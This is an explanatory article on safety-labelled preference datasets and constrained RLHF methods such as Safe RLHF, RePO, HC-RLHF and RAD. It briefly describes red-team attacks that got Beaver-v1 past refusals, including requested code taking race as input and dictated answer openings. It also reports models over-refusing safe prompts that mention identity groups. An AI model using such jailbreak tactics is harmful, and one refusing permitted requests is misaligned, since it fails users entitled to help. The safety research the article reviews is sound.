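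Several things could explain why combined labels did so much better here than in BeaverTails. Win rates above 80% leave less room for improvement. The annotators also gave their overall preference in the same stage as the two separate rankings, with GPT-4's analysis in front of them, so they may have considered helpfulness and harm separately before combining them. If so, part of the benefit of labelling them separately may come from making annotators consider each criterion, and combined labels collected this way would keep some of that benefit.

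The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the choice of labels. Combined labels from PKU-SafeRLHF beat separate labels from BeaverTails on both criteria for all three models. The gap in harmlessness for the Llama 2 version was almost 25 points.

Ji and colleagues also directly compared models trained on the separate labels of PKU-SafeRLHF with models trained on those of BeaverTails. The PKU-SafeRLHF models won 80.86% to 90.25% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 86.50% to 92.33% on harmlessness. The researchers take this as proof of the newer dataset's quality, but the two datasets differ in their questions, answers and guidelines. BeaverTails also lacks answers from the two newer models. Training a model on its own answers exposes it to the mistakes it makes, and BeaverTails improved harmlessness most in the model that had supplied the dataset's answers.

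The earlier experiment's comparison with Anthropic's data has a similar mismatch. Those conversations run over several turns, many of which have little to do with helpfulness or harm, and the answers come mostly from much larger models. Ji and colleagues found that Alpaca-7B trained on them often declined to answer or gave too little detail. This shows that Anthropic's data suited this model and test poorly, but it doesn't isolate the effect of separate labels.

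### Who judges the models

The Peking group designed the datasets, trained the models and ran the comparisons, often with another model as the judge. GPT-4 decided the win rates in the BeaverTails experiment, but the PKU-SafeRLHF paper doesn't name the judge for its win rates. If it was GPT-4, the same model helped label the training data and assess the result. The paper also recommends the group's own reward and cost models as evaluators, and such judges would favour models trained to score well on similar ones.

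Some evidence supports the use of GPT-4. In the quality checks for PKU-SafeRLHF, it agreed with the researchers 86.2% of the time, slightly more often than the crowdworkers did (83.8%), so it can apparently apply the group's rules about as well as a trained annotator. GPT-4 also agreed with the annotators 82.3% of the time, but this isn't independent confirmation because they had seen its suggestions before labelling.

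Dai and colleagues had both GPT-4 and people compare their models, and expressed the results as Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Dai and colleagues' final model led Alpaca-7B on helpfulness by 364 points according to people and 245 according to GPT-4, or win rates of about 89% and 80%. On harmlessness the leads were 238 and 268 points, or about 80% and 82%. They call the two evaluations almost consistent, and both show that the model improved. But the two helpfulness win rates differ by nine percentage points, which is more than any of the gaps between separate and combined labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, so changing the judge could matter more than changing the labels.

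Judges also disagree more about some models than others. To test moderation methods for BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues compared safety judgements from people, GPT-4 and their own classifier. The three disagreed most about answers from the two Alpaca models, and much less about answers from better-aligned chatbots. Every win rate in the two tables above is against an Alpaca model.

### What an audit found in Anthropic's comparisons

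Researchers outside both groups have examined what annotators choose when a dataset records only which answer is less harmful. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They first read 400 conversations from the harmlessness part to develop a set of categories, and then labelled a random 10% of its 42,000 preferred conversations:

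- **Acceptable**, 11.8%: the model refused for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful.
- **Unhelpful**, 44.5%: the model misunderstood, repeated the question or produced nonsense.
- **Harmful**, 43.7%: the model answered the hostile request or expressed harmful opinions, and won only because the other answer was worse.

The researchers did the labelling themselves and read most conversations only once. When they labelled 400 of them again, the totals barely changed, but individual judgements often did. Agreement was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One disputed reply said that the Black Lives Matter movement should be less confrontational, which one reader found harmful and another acceptable. On the same scale, the BeaverTails safety labels would score about 0.63 and its helpfulness rankings about 0.25. The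 audit's exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but no plausible amount of disagreement would raise the 12% to a majority.

The audit makes a good case for safety labels. A ranking can't show whether the winning answer is safe or just less dangerous, but BeaverTails labels each answer's safety. Separate helpfulness rankings address the audit's other large category. If a garbled reply beats a dangerous one on harmlessness, a model trained on that comparison alone may learn to produce garbled replies. A helpfulness ranking of the same pair discourages this.

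Chehbouni and colleagues then used DPO to train three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, chosen because they had received little safety training. After training on Anthropic's helpfulness data alone, the models refused at most 1.4% of the unsafe prompts in a test called XSTest. With the harmlessness data added, they refused 44% to 63% of the unsafe prompts, but also 16% to 34% of the safe ones. The researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies counted as refusals were probably confused ones like those the annotators had preferred.

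Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. In a version of the test with safe prompts about 50 identity terms, the model based on GPT-2 refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in Anthropic's harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appear more often in the helpfulness data. When the researchers removed every training example whose prompt contained one of the terms, refusals fell for almost all the groups.

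Anthropic used different prompts for the two criteria, which helps to explain this result. The helpfulness conversations are about topics like cooking and holidays, while the harmlessness ones contain slurs and questions about crime, so a model can learn to refuse whenever certain words appear. BeaverTails ranks answers to the same questions on both criteria, which removes that shortcut. But nearly all its questions are hostile, so training on it alone would still include few harmless questions that mention the same groups.

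The audit covers BeaverTails itself in less detail. Chehbouni and colleagues trained a classifier on their own labels and applied it to the answers they counted as harmless. It marked 19% of these as unhelpful, well below the 44.5% in Anthropic's data, but it had been trained on Anthropic's conversations and recognised unhelpful replies with only 79% accuracy even there. It's also unclear which answers the classifier assessed. Chehbouni and colleagues describe 55% of BeaverTails outputs as harmless, while Ji and colleagues report 44.64% safe and 55.36% unsafe. The auditors may have swapped the two figures or counted only preferred answers.

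Chehbouni and colleagues also object to treating helpfulness and harmlessness as inherently opposed. They surveyed 100 influential papers that cite Anthropic's work and found that half mentioned a trade-off or a downside of safety, often as if it were inevitable. The two aims do conflict when someone asks for help with a murder. But refusing an innocent question because it mentions Muslims makes a model no safer, and better data could correct that error without reducing safety.

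As a remedy, they propose handling privacy leaks, prejudice and help with crime as separate problems, each with its own experts and data. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF partly separate these harms by recording the categories of harm in each answer. But Safe RLHF combines all the categories in one cost score, so a model can offset a rise in one kind of harm with a fall in another.

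## How does Safe RLHF turn harm labels into a training constraint?

Safe RLHF combines safety labels with harmlessness rankings to train a cost model, which gives unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones. The labels are needed because rankings alone don't separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, a distinction the training algorithm needs to limit harm. Training then keeps the chatbot's average cost below a chosen limit.

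### A harm score with a meaningful zero

Each training example for the cost model contains a prompt $x$ and two answers, of which annotators ranked $y_a$ as more harmful than $y_b$. Each answer also has a safety label, which Dai and colleagues write as a sign $s$: $+1$ for unsafe and $-1$ for safe. The cost model $C$ reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_a) - C(x,y_b)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_a\, C(x,y_a)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_b\, C(x,y_b)\big)\big]$$

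The first expectation is a pairwise term with the same form as a reward model's loss, except that a higher score means more harm. The second is a classification term that pushes scores above zero for unsafe answers and below zero for safe ones.

Suppose the cost model scores the serial killer instructions at 3 and the refusal at −4. The gap is 7, so the pairwise loss is only about 0.001. Scores of 9 and 2 would have the same gap and the same pairwise loss, even though the refusal would now count as unsafe. The classification term penalizes this error by raising the refusal's contribution to the loss from 0.02 to 2.13.

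Dai and colleagues point out that the classification term is also a kind of comparison. Imagine an answer $y_0$ that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a real answer $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is

$$\sigma\big(C(x,y) - 0\big) = \sigma\big(C(x,y)\big)$$

This comes to about 95% for the instructions and 2% for the refusal. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the safety label records whether each answer is safe or unsafe. The cost is therefore the model's estimate of the log-odds that an answer is unsafe.

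To measure how much the safety labels contribute, the researchers also trained a model on the rankings alone. It ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly but matched only 55.4% of the safety labels. On data from the same round, the full cost model ranked 74.47% of pairs correctly and matched 95.62% of the labels. A low match is expected when zero is the threshold between safe and unsafe answers, because rankings don't determine where zero falls. But the researchers also found that the scores of safe and unsafe answers overlapped too much for any other threshold to work. Rankings compare answers to the same prompt, so they don't make a score of 2 on one prompt comparable with a score of 2 on another.

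### From every answer to the average answer

With a reward model $R$ for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, Dai and colleagues first state the problem in its strict form:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the chatbot's adjustable parameters. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this condition, since a language model gives some probability to almost any string of words and training samples only a few of them. The researchers therefore limit the average cost instead. They define

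$$J_R(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big], \qquad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d$$

and maximise $J_R$ subject to $J_C \le 0$. The constant $d$ sets a safety margin. With $d = 0$, the average cost may sit right on the boundary between safe and unsafe, while $d = 3$ requires an average of −3 or lower. Dai and colleagues used 0 in their first round of training and 3 in the next two. Even with a margin, very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones, a weakness that later methods try to correct.

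### How the multiplier moves

The researchers turn the constrained problem into one without a constraint by adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, which sets the weight on cost:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

If the chatbot breaks the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and raising $\lambda$ increases the expression without bound. If it stays below the limit, $J_C$ is negative, and the expression is largest at $\lambda = 0$, where only helpfulness counts. The chatbot that minimises this maximum must therefore respect the limit.

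Training approximates this by alternating small steps. The algorithm adjusts the chatbot using the current $\lambda$, then updates $\lambda$ by the rule

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\, \lambda\, J_C$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Working with the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ above zero. Because the cost of a single batch is noisy, Dai and colleagues estimate $J_C$ from a moving average of recent costs.

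An invented example uses the settings from Safe RLHF's third round, $d = 3$, $\alpha = 0.04$ and a starting $\lambda$ of 1. If the average cost is −1, most answers may be safe, but $J_C$ is 2 and the chatbot is over the limit. The update adds 0.08 to $\ln \lambda$, which raises $\lambda$ to about 1.083. If the average cost then drops to −5, $J_C$ is −2 and $\lambda$ falls to about 0.993. It ends slightly below 1 because each step in $\ln \lambda$ is proportional to the current $\lambda$, which was higher at the start of the second step.

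Over many updates, this proportionality makes $\lambda$ rise faster when the limit is broken than it falls when the limit is satisfied. Ten updates at an average cost of −1 would raise $\lambda$ from 1 to about 4, while ten at −5 would lower it only to about 0.55. After fourteen updates at −1, $\lambda$ would pass 60. The chatbot should respond to the growing penalty long before that, but the rule as printed sets no upper bound on $\lambda$ if it doesn't.

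### What the multiplier changes in the chatbot

For example, a refusal of a harmful request might have a reward of 1 and a cost of −4, while a harmful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3. Training scores each reply as reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, which gives $1 + 4\lambda$ for the refusal and $4 - 3\lambda$ for the harmful answer. The refusal scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At $\lambda = 1$, the refusal scores 5 and the harmful answer scores 1.

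A high multiplier can also favour refusing a harmless request. Suppose that a useful answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of −3, while a refusal again has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. Both are safe, but the refusal's slightly lower cost gives it the higher combined score when $\lambda$ is above 3. Lowering $\lambda$ once the chatbot meets the limit should reduce this pressure to refuse.

The optimiser is PPO, with separate estimates for reward and cost. Dai and colleagues also include the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. They subtract it from the reward and add it to the cost, both times with weight $\beta$, then combine the two and divide by $1 + \lambda$. Writing $k$ for the drift, measured as the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, the result is

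$$\frac{(R - \beta k) - \lambda\,(C + \beta k)}{1 + \lambda} = \frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda} - \beta k$$

The drift penalty therefore keeps the same weight whatever the value of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$, reward and cost each count for half, and at $\lambda = 4$, for one fifth and four fifths. (In their 2023 preprint, Dai and colleagues put only half of $\beta$ into each part, which halves the total penalty but leaves it just as independent of $\lambda$.)

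Another loss trains the chatbot to keep imitating the example answers from the original Alpaca data. Developers often use a model's pretraining text for this purpose, but the researchers didn't have access to LLaMA's. They reduced the weight on this loss from 8 in the first round to 2 in the second and 1 in the third.

### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and named the resulting chatbots Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. In each round, the current chatbot wrote three to six answers to each prompt, and annotators labelled and ranked them. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models and used them to train the chatbot. The chatbot from one round was the starting point and reference model for the next.

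Prompts from existing safety collections became less useful as the model improved. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers attacked the latest model themselves and added prompts that exposed new weaknesses. These made up 464 of about 4,900 prompts in the second round and 636 of about 5,550 in the third. Another 1,450 to 1,500 prompts per round were unrelated to safety.

Many successful attacks relied on the model's tendency to follow instructions. Beaver-v1 would not say outright how to judge officials by race, but it complied when the researchers asked for a Python program that took race as an input. When they dictated the opening words of an answer about owning a slave, it finished the sentence. It also refused to name an ideal murder weapon, but then discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns. Beaver-v3 turned down all three requests. The paper presents these cases as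 illustrations, so they are weak evidence of how often Beaver-v3 would resist similar attacks.

The new answers also changed the mix of safe and unsafe pairs. In the first round, both answers were unsafe in 44% of the pairs and both were safe in 41%. By the third round, both were unsafe in only 6% and both were safe in 83%, so the cost model had to learn mostly from comparisons between two safe answers. The table gives the accuracy of the cost and reward models on held-out data. The last column is for a pair of "unified" models that the researchers trained on a balanced mixture of data from all three rounds and used to evaluate chatbots.

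| Model and task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, ranking by helpfulness | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, ranking by harm | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

The cost model's accuracy at telling safe answers from unsafe ones fell by 11 points after the first round, from 95.62%. Harder prompts probably explain some of the fall, since the new attacks often produced answers that mixed a refusal with dangerous details. The first-round figure may also have been too high, because test pairs could share answers with training pairs.

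The cost model's third-round accuracy of 85.88% is less impressive than it looks, because about 89% of the answers in that round's pairs were safe. If the test set had the same mix, a model that called every answer safe would have scored higher, but it would be useless for training because it would never flag an unsafe answer. Overall accuracy doesn't show how many of the remaining unsafe answers the cost model caught, and those are the ones that matter in late training.

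The trained chatbots still improved a great deal. Annotators judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. People also rated Beaver-v3 well above Alpaca-7B on both helpfulness and harmlessness (see the Elo scores in the previous section). The third round mainly improved helpfulness, while most answers stayed harmless. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the multiplier, which shifts training toward helpfulness once the chatbot is safe enough.

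That explanation is plausible, but other settings changed between rounds too. In the third round, the researchers started from a stronger chatbot, halved the weight on imitating Alpaca's answers, doubled the starting value of $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1 and used a different mix of prompts. The experiment shows that three rounds of the full procedure work, but not how much of the gain came from the constraint.

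The evaluation prompts were questions written for the 14 categories of harm, questions from public datasets held out of training, and a tenth of the prompts from each round of attacks. The 2.45% is therefore a failure rate on difficult questions, many from the same sources and attackers as the training data. Ordinary users would probably see harmful answers less often, and a determined attacker with new methods would see them more often.

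The procedure was not cheap, but a university group could afford it. Each round took about two weeks of annotation and one week of quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training. Dai and colleagues put the total cost at around $70,000 for annotation and $120,000 for training equipment.

### Could a fixed weight do as well?

A simpler method subtracts cost from reward at a constant ratio. Dai and colleagues trained models on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, and used GPT-4 to compare each model with Alpaca-7B. Values of 0.5 and below, or 5 and above, improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Models trained with values of 1 and 2 did better, but still improved less than Safe RLHF's.

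In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should match the adaptive one. Suppose that adaptive training settles at some value $\lambda^*$. Leaving aside the imitation loss, the best possible chatbot for that value follows from the formula for the RLHF optimum, with the combined score $S$ in place of the reward:

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,S(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad S = \frac{R - \lambda^* C}{1+\lambda^*}$$

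The formula depends on the value of $\lambda^*$ but not on how training reached it. A run that used $\lambda^*$ from the start would therefore train toward the same best chatbot.

Real training stops well before that target, so the path it takes can matter. A multiplier that starts high and then falls might remove harmful answers early and leave the rest of the run for improving helpfulness. The researchers also tested only seven weights, with none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5, so the best weight may be one they didn't test.

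The two methods may also have scaled their scores differently, because the fixed-weight score, as printed, is not divided by $1 + \nu$. With $\nu$ at 100, one point of cost would then lower the score by 100 points, while the drift penalty stayed the same. In Safe RLHF with $\lambda$ at 100, one point of cost would lower the score by slightly less than one point. Some of the damage at high fixed weights could therefore have come from the chatbot drifting too far from its reference model, and that damage would be weak evidence for an adaptive weight.

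A fairer test would fix the weight at the value where a successful adaptive run settles, train again with the same division, and repeat both runs several times. If the results matched, the adaptive method would still save developers from searching for the weight. It also lets them set a limit on harm, which is easier to interpret than a ratio between two learned scores. But it still needs tuning, since Dai and colleagues changed $d$, $\alpha$ and the starting value of $\lambda$ between rounds.

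Safe RLHF also tested replacing the cost model's scores with the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier. This improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did, in line with the BeaverTails experiment that used 14 classifiers. A classifier only has to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. The rankings used to train the cost model also show which of two unsafe answers is worse, so training can reward the chatbot for giving less harmful answers even before they are safe.

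### A test by another group

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue for a fixed weight of a different kind. Their method maximises

$$J_R(\theta) - \lambda \max\big(J_C(\theta),\, 0\big)$$

with $\lambda$ held constant. The penalty disappears whenever the average cost is within the limit, whereas the fixed-weight runs of Dai and colleagues kept rewarding lower cost however safe the chatbot became. People compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Counting ties as half a win, the new model won about 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness.

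This shows that Safe RLHF's adaptive multiplier isn't necessary for a good result, but not that a fixed penalty is better, because Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model. They trained the new one, a classifier, on 2,500 examples with safety labels but no rankings, many of them chosen to cover jailbreaks. The test also contained jailbreaks, so the new examples may account for much of the improvement. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects of the cost model and the penalty, and leave this for future work.

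They compared adaptive and fixed weights using their own cost model. An adaptive $\lambda$ that ranged from 3 to 10 brought nearly half of the unsafe jailbreak answers below the safety threshold. A fixed $\lambda$ of 30 brought all of them below it but made many much less helpful. Since the fixed value was at least three times any value in the adaptive run, the comparison mostly shows the effect of a heavier penalty.

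Pandit and colleagues also criticise Dai and colleagues' cost-model loss. Even when both answers in a pair are safe, the pairwise term pushes the riskier one towards a higher cost. They worry that this could raise a safe answer's cost above zero, because $K$ answers to a prompt have only $K$ safety labels but produce $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons. In their example, five answers are enough for this to happen.

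The example seems to rest on a miscount of the safety labels. In the loss as Dai and colleagues print it, every pair contributes the safety labels of both its answers, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. If the safer answer has a cost of −0.9, as Pandit and colleagues assume, and there is one label for each comparison, the loss is smallest when the riskier answer has a cost of −0.45, which is still safe. By the same reasoning, for any number of answers, if all the safer alternatives have negative costs, the best-fitting cost for the riskier safe answer is also negative.

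A real cost model can make mistakes that the ideal solution would avoid. Pandit and colleagues give examples in which Safe RLHF's cost model flags harmless text that contains words such as "lockpick" or "unethical". In their test on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF chatbot, the cost model classified only 94 as safe, although human experts confirmed that at least 714 were. That is hard to reconcile with the roughly 86% accuracy that Dai and colleagues report. The two groups used different prompts and standards of harm, but such a large gap could also mean that they ran the cost model differently. Finding out would require testing it on a shared set of answers.

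### Safe RLHF for images

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with Safe RLHF, extends the method to models that answer questions about images. It introduces a dataset, BeaverTails-V, with separate rankings for helpfulness and safety, and adds an adjustable weight to the classification term in the cost model's loss. Learning to rank harm took more data than learning to rank helpfulness. With 5,000 preference pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model 54.5%. With 15,000, the cost model reached 79.3%.

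Training sometimes collapsed when the multiplier $\lambda$ had no upper limit, so the researchers set one. In the run they describe, $\lambda$ quickly rose to this limit, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, then oscillated and finally fell to zero. They trained three image-text models with about 7 billion parameters each. On the BeaverTails-V test, judged by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the trained models beat their starting versions in 58% to 69% of comparisons on safety and 63% to 77% on helpfulness. Training one of the models, LLaVA-1.5, with PPO for safety alone gave a much higher safety win rate of 95.7%.

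The researchers also compared fixed and adaptive weights on another of the models, Qwen2-VL. The fixed-weight results depended heavily on the value chosen, and extreme values produced gibberish. With the adaptive multiplier, win rates for both qualities stayed near 70% whatever the starting value of $\lambda$. This is good evidence that the adaptive method is easier to set up. But the researchers write that a fixed weight can hardly achieve both aims "without a carefully-assigned initial value", so a carefully chosen one might do just as well.

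## What does a limit on average cost guarantee, and can it be made stricter?

A limit on average cost allows unsafe answers as long as safe ones offset them. Suppose a chatbot answers nine prompts safely and responds to a tenth with working instructions for a bomb. If the cost model gives each safe answer a score of −4 and the bomb instructions a score of +6, the average is −3, which meets the limit that Dai and colleagues used in their later rounds of Safe RLHF.

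Averaging only the positive part of each cost, so that every safe answer counts as zero, gives 0.6. This average is zero only when all ten answers are safe. The plain average can also hide an unsafe answer getting worse. If the cost of each of the nine safe answers fell from −4 to −5, the cost of the tenth could rise to +15 and the chatbot would still meet the limit.

Researchers have proposed several stricter limits since 2024. The limits differ in how they treat the worst answers, but all of them apply to a learned cost score, which can miss real harm.

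### Penalising each unsafe answer

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this offsetting "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, returns to the strict condition that Dai and colleagues stated first and then relaxed, and that SafeDPO, a variant of DPO, also starts from: every answer should have a cost of zero or less. RePO maximises

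$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\, 0)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In the ten-answer example, the penalty is $0.6\lambda$, and making the nine safe answers even safer does nothing to reduce it.

Peng and colleagues prove that this objective is equivalent to the strict condition if $\lambda$ can grow without bound, because any chance of an unsafe answer would then bring an unlimited penalty. A real language model can't fully meet that condition, and the researchers cap $\lambda$, so RePO discourages unsafe answers but doesn't rule them out.

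During training, RePO sorts each batch of answers by the sign of their cost. For safe answers, only the reward counts. For unsafe ones, the algorithm combines reward and cost as Safe RLHF does, subtracting $\lambda$ times the cost and dividing by $1+\lambda$. It then updates the penalty:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \min\big(\lambda + \alpha \cdot \text{average of } \max(C, 0),\; \lambda_{\max}\big)$$

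Unlike Safe RLHF's multiplier, this $\lambda$ never falls. For Alpaca-7B, the researchers let $\lambda$ range from 1 to 15 and set $\alpha$ to 0.1, so a batch like the ten answers would raise $\lambda$ by 0.06. With a limit of zero, Safe RLHF would lower its multiplier after the same batch.

RePO should also reduce one pressure to refuse harmless requests, because a refusal gets no credit for having a lower cost than a useful answer that is already safe. However, RePO depends heavily on where the cost model puts zero. When $\lambda$ reaches 15, the reward counts in full for an answer that scores just below zero, but only one-sixteenth as much for one that scores just above it.

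To test for safety compensation, Peng and colleagues chose training prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below the limit, even though nearly half its answers were unsafe. Safe RLHF made little further progress on these prompts. Late in training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with only a few under RePO.

They then compared the two methods on two starting models. The last column gives the change in average reward from the starting model.

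| Starting model | Method | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4o | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.08% | 72.03% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | 91.46% | 68.60% | +0.16 |

The results for Alpaca-7B show that a trained model's safe answers can offset its unsafe ones in the average cost. Safe RLHF's average cost was −12.50, far below zero, yet more than 9% of its answers scored as unsafe. RePO's average was only slightly lower, at −13.85, but it gave less than half as many unsafe answers.

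Some of RePO's lead could come from other differences in training, though Peng and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of the new penalty alone. For Alpaca-7B, they compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had trained and published. They trained both versions of Llama 3.2-3B themselves, but used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO.

The gap between the two safety columns matters more for what RePO can guarantee. The first column comes from the same cost model that guided the training. The second comes from GPT-4o and covers about 500 prompts, mostly from another group's tests of malicious instructions, hate speech and physical danger. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on that group's prompts because they thought it might be inaccurate there.

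The GPT-4o evaluation also used a different standard of safety, so the fall from 96% to 72% doesn't measure the cost model's error. RePO lost its near-perfect safety score in this evaluation but still led Safe RLHF by more than 20 points, which suggests that its benefit carries over to other prompts.

### How sure can a developer be of the average?

A chatbot can also meet a limit by luck, because training estimates the average cost from a sample of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with HC-RLHF, which tests the trained model on prompts held back from training.

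HC-RLHF splits the prompts into two parts. On one part, it trains a candidate model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the average cost that grows with the spread of the costs. The candidate then answers the $m$ prompts in the other part, and the algorithm calculates an upper bound on its average cost:

$$U = \bar{C} + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\, \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the costs, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error, and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which is commonly used to estimate averages from samples. If $U$ is at or below the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can go back to the earlier model.

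For the ten answers in the opening example, $s/\sqrt{m}$ is 1. With $\delta = 0.1$, $t$ is about 1.38 and $U$ is about −1.6, so the chatbot would pass a test with a limit of zero. With 1,000 prompts and the same mix of answers, $U$ would be about −2.9. The larger sample makes the estimate of the average more certain, but one answer in ten is still unsafe.

At most 10% of all HC-RLHF runs, including those whose candidate fails the test, should return a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit. This does not mean that each answer has a 90% chance of being safe, or that 90% of the returned models meet the limit. If every candidate were very slightly over the limit, about one in ten would pass the test, and every returned model would exceed it.

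The proof assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution, which is a reasonable approximation for a large sample unless a few rare, extreme costs dominate the average. The proof also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee can weaken if rare harmful requests become common or users reword them to avoid detection.

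HC-RLHF trains its cost model on harmlessness rankings alone, without the safety labels that make zero the boundary between safe and unsafe answers in Safe RLHF. A cost limit of zero in HC-RLHF therefore has no clear connection to that boundary, however confident the developer is of meeting the limit.

The researchers checked the guarantee in 30 runs with Qwen2-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and none returned a model over the limit. If the runs were independent, this would be just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. But they reused the same data, so they weren't fully independent. Every candidate also passed the final test, so the runs don't show whether the test would reject a model over the limit.

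The pessimistic limit has somewhat better support. In one run at each of five limits with Llama 3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12, the strictest. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful 46 times and Safe RLHF's 29 times, with the rest tied. The lead is modest and the test small, but the result suggests that aiming below the limit helps even without the formal guarantee.

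### Putting more weight on the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of only its average. Its method, RAD, is based on first-order stochastic dominance. To check for dominance, we can sort the costs of the starting model's answers from lowest to highest, do the same for the trained model, and compare the two lists position by position. The trained model's costs should be no higher at any position, so safer refusals couldn't make up for a higher cost on its worst answer.

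RAD trains on a relaxed version of this condition:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\, \max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\; 0\big)\, dq \;\ge\; \kappa$$

$Q(q)$ is the cost at position $q$ in the sorted list, where $q$ runs from 0 for the safest answer to 1 for the most harmful. The weights $w(q)$ set how much each position matters, and $\kappa$ is the required improvement.

The relaxation gives up much of the protection because it counts only the positions that improved. Suppose the starting model had nine answers with a cost of 0 and one with a cost of 3, and training changed these costs to −4 and +6, respectively. With equal weights, the measured improvement is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the model would satisfy a $\kappa$ of 3 even though its worst answer had become more harmful.

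The average cost in this example falls by 3.3 rather than 3.6 because the average also counts the worse answer. A model that lowers its average cost by $\kappa$ always satisfies the equal-weight version of RAD, but a model can satisfy RAD without lowering its average that far. So this constraint, as written, is weaker than the one it replaces. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average improves by the full amount if no position gets worse, and report that training typically comes close to this by the end.

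Unequal weights can make RAD stricter about rare harms. One choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes, here the most harmful tenth of answers. In the example, that average rises from 3 to 6, so the model would fail any CVaR version of RAD that required the average to fall.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven sets of weights, three times each, and used their cost model to count safe answers to BeaverTails test prompts. With Safe RLHF, 93% of answers were safe. With RAD, the figure was 97% using CVaR, 92% using equal weights, and 88% when the weight was concentrated around a single position in the list. So the paper's claim that RAD models consistently produce more safe answers than Safe RLHF is true of most but not all versions.

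The CVaR model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the worst tenth of its answers, as its weights were designed to achieve. It also got lower helpfulness scores from the reward model. Two versions called power and exponential, whose weights rise gradually toward the worst answers, reached 96% without a clear loss of helpfulness.

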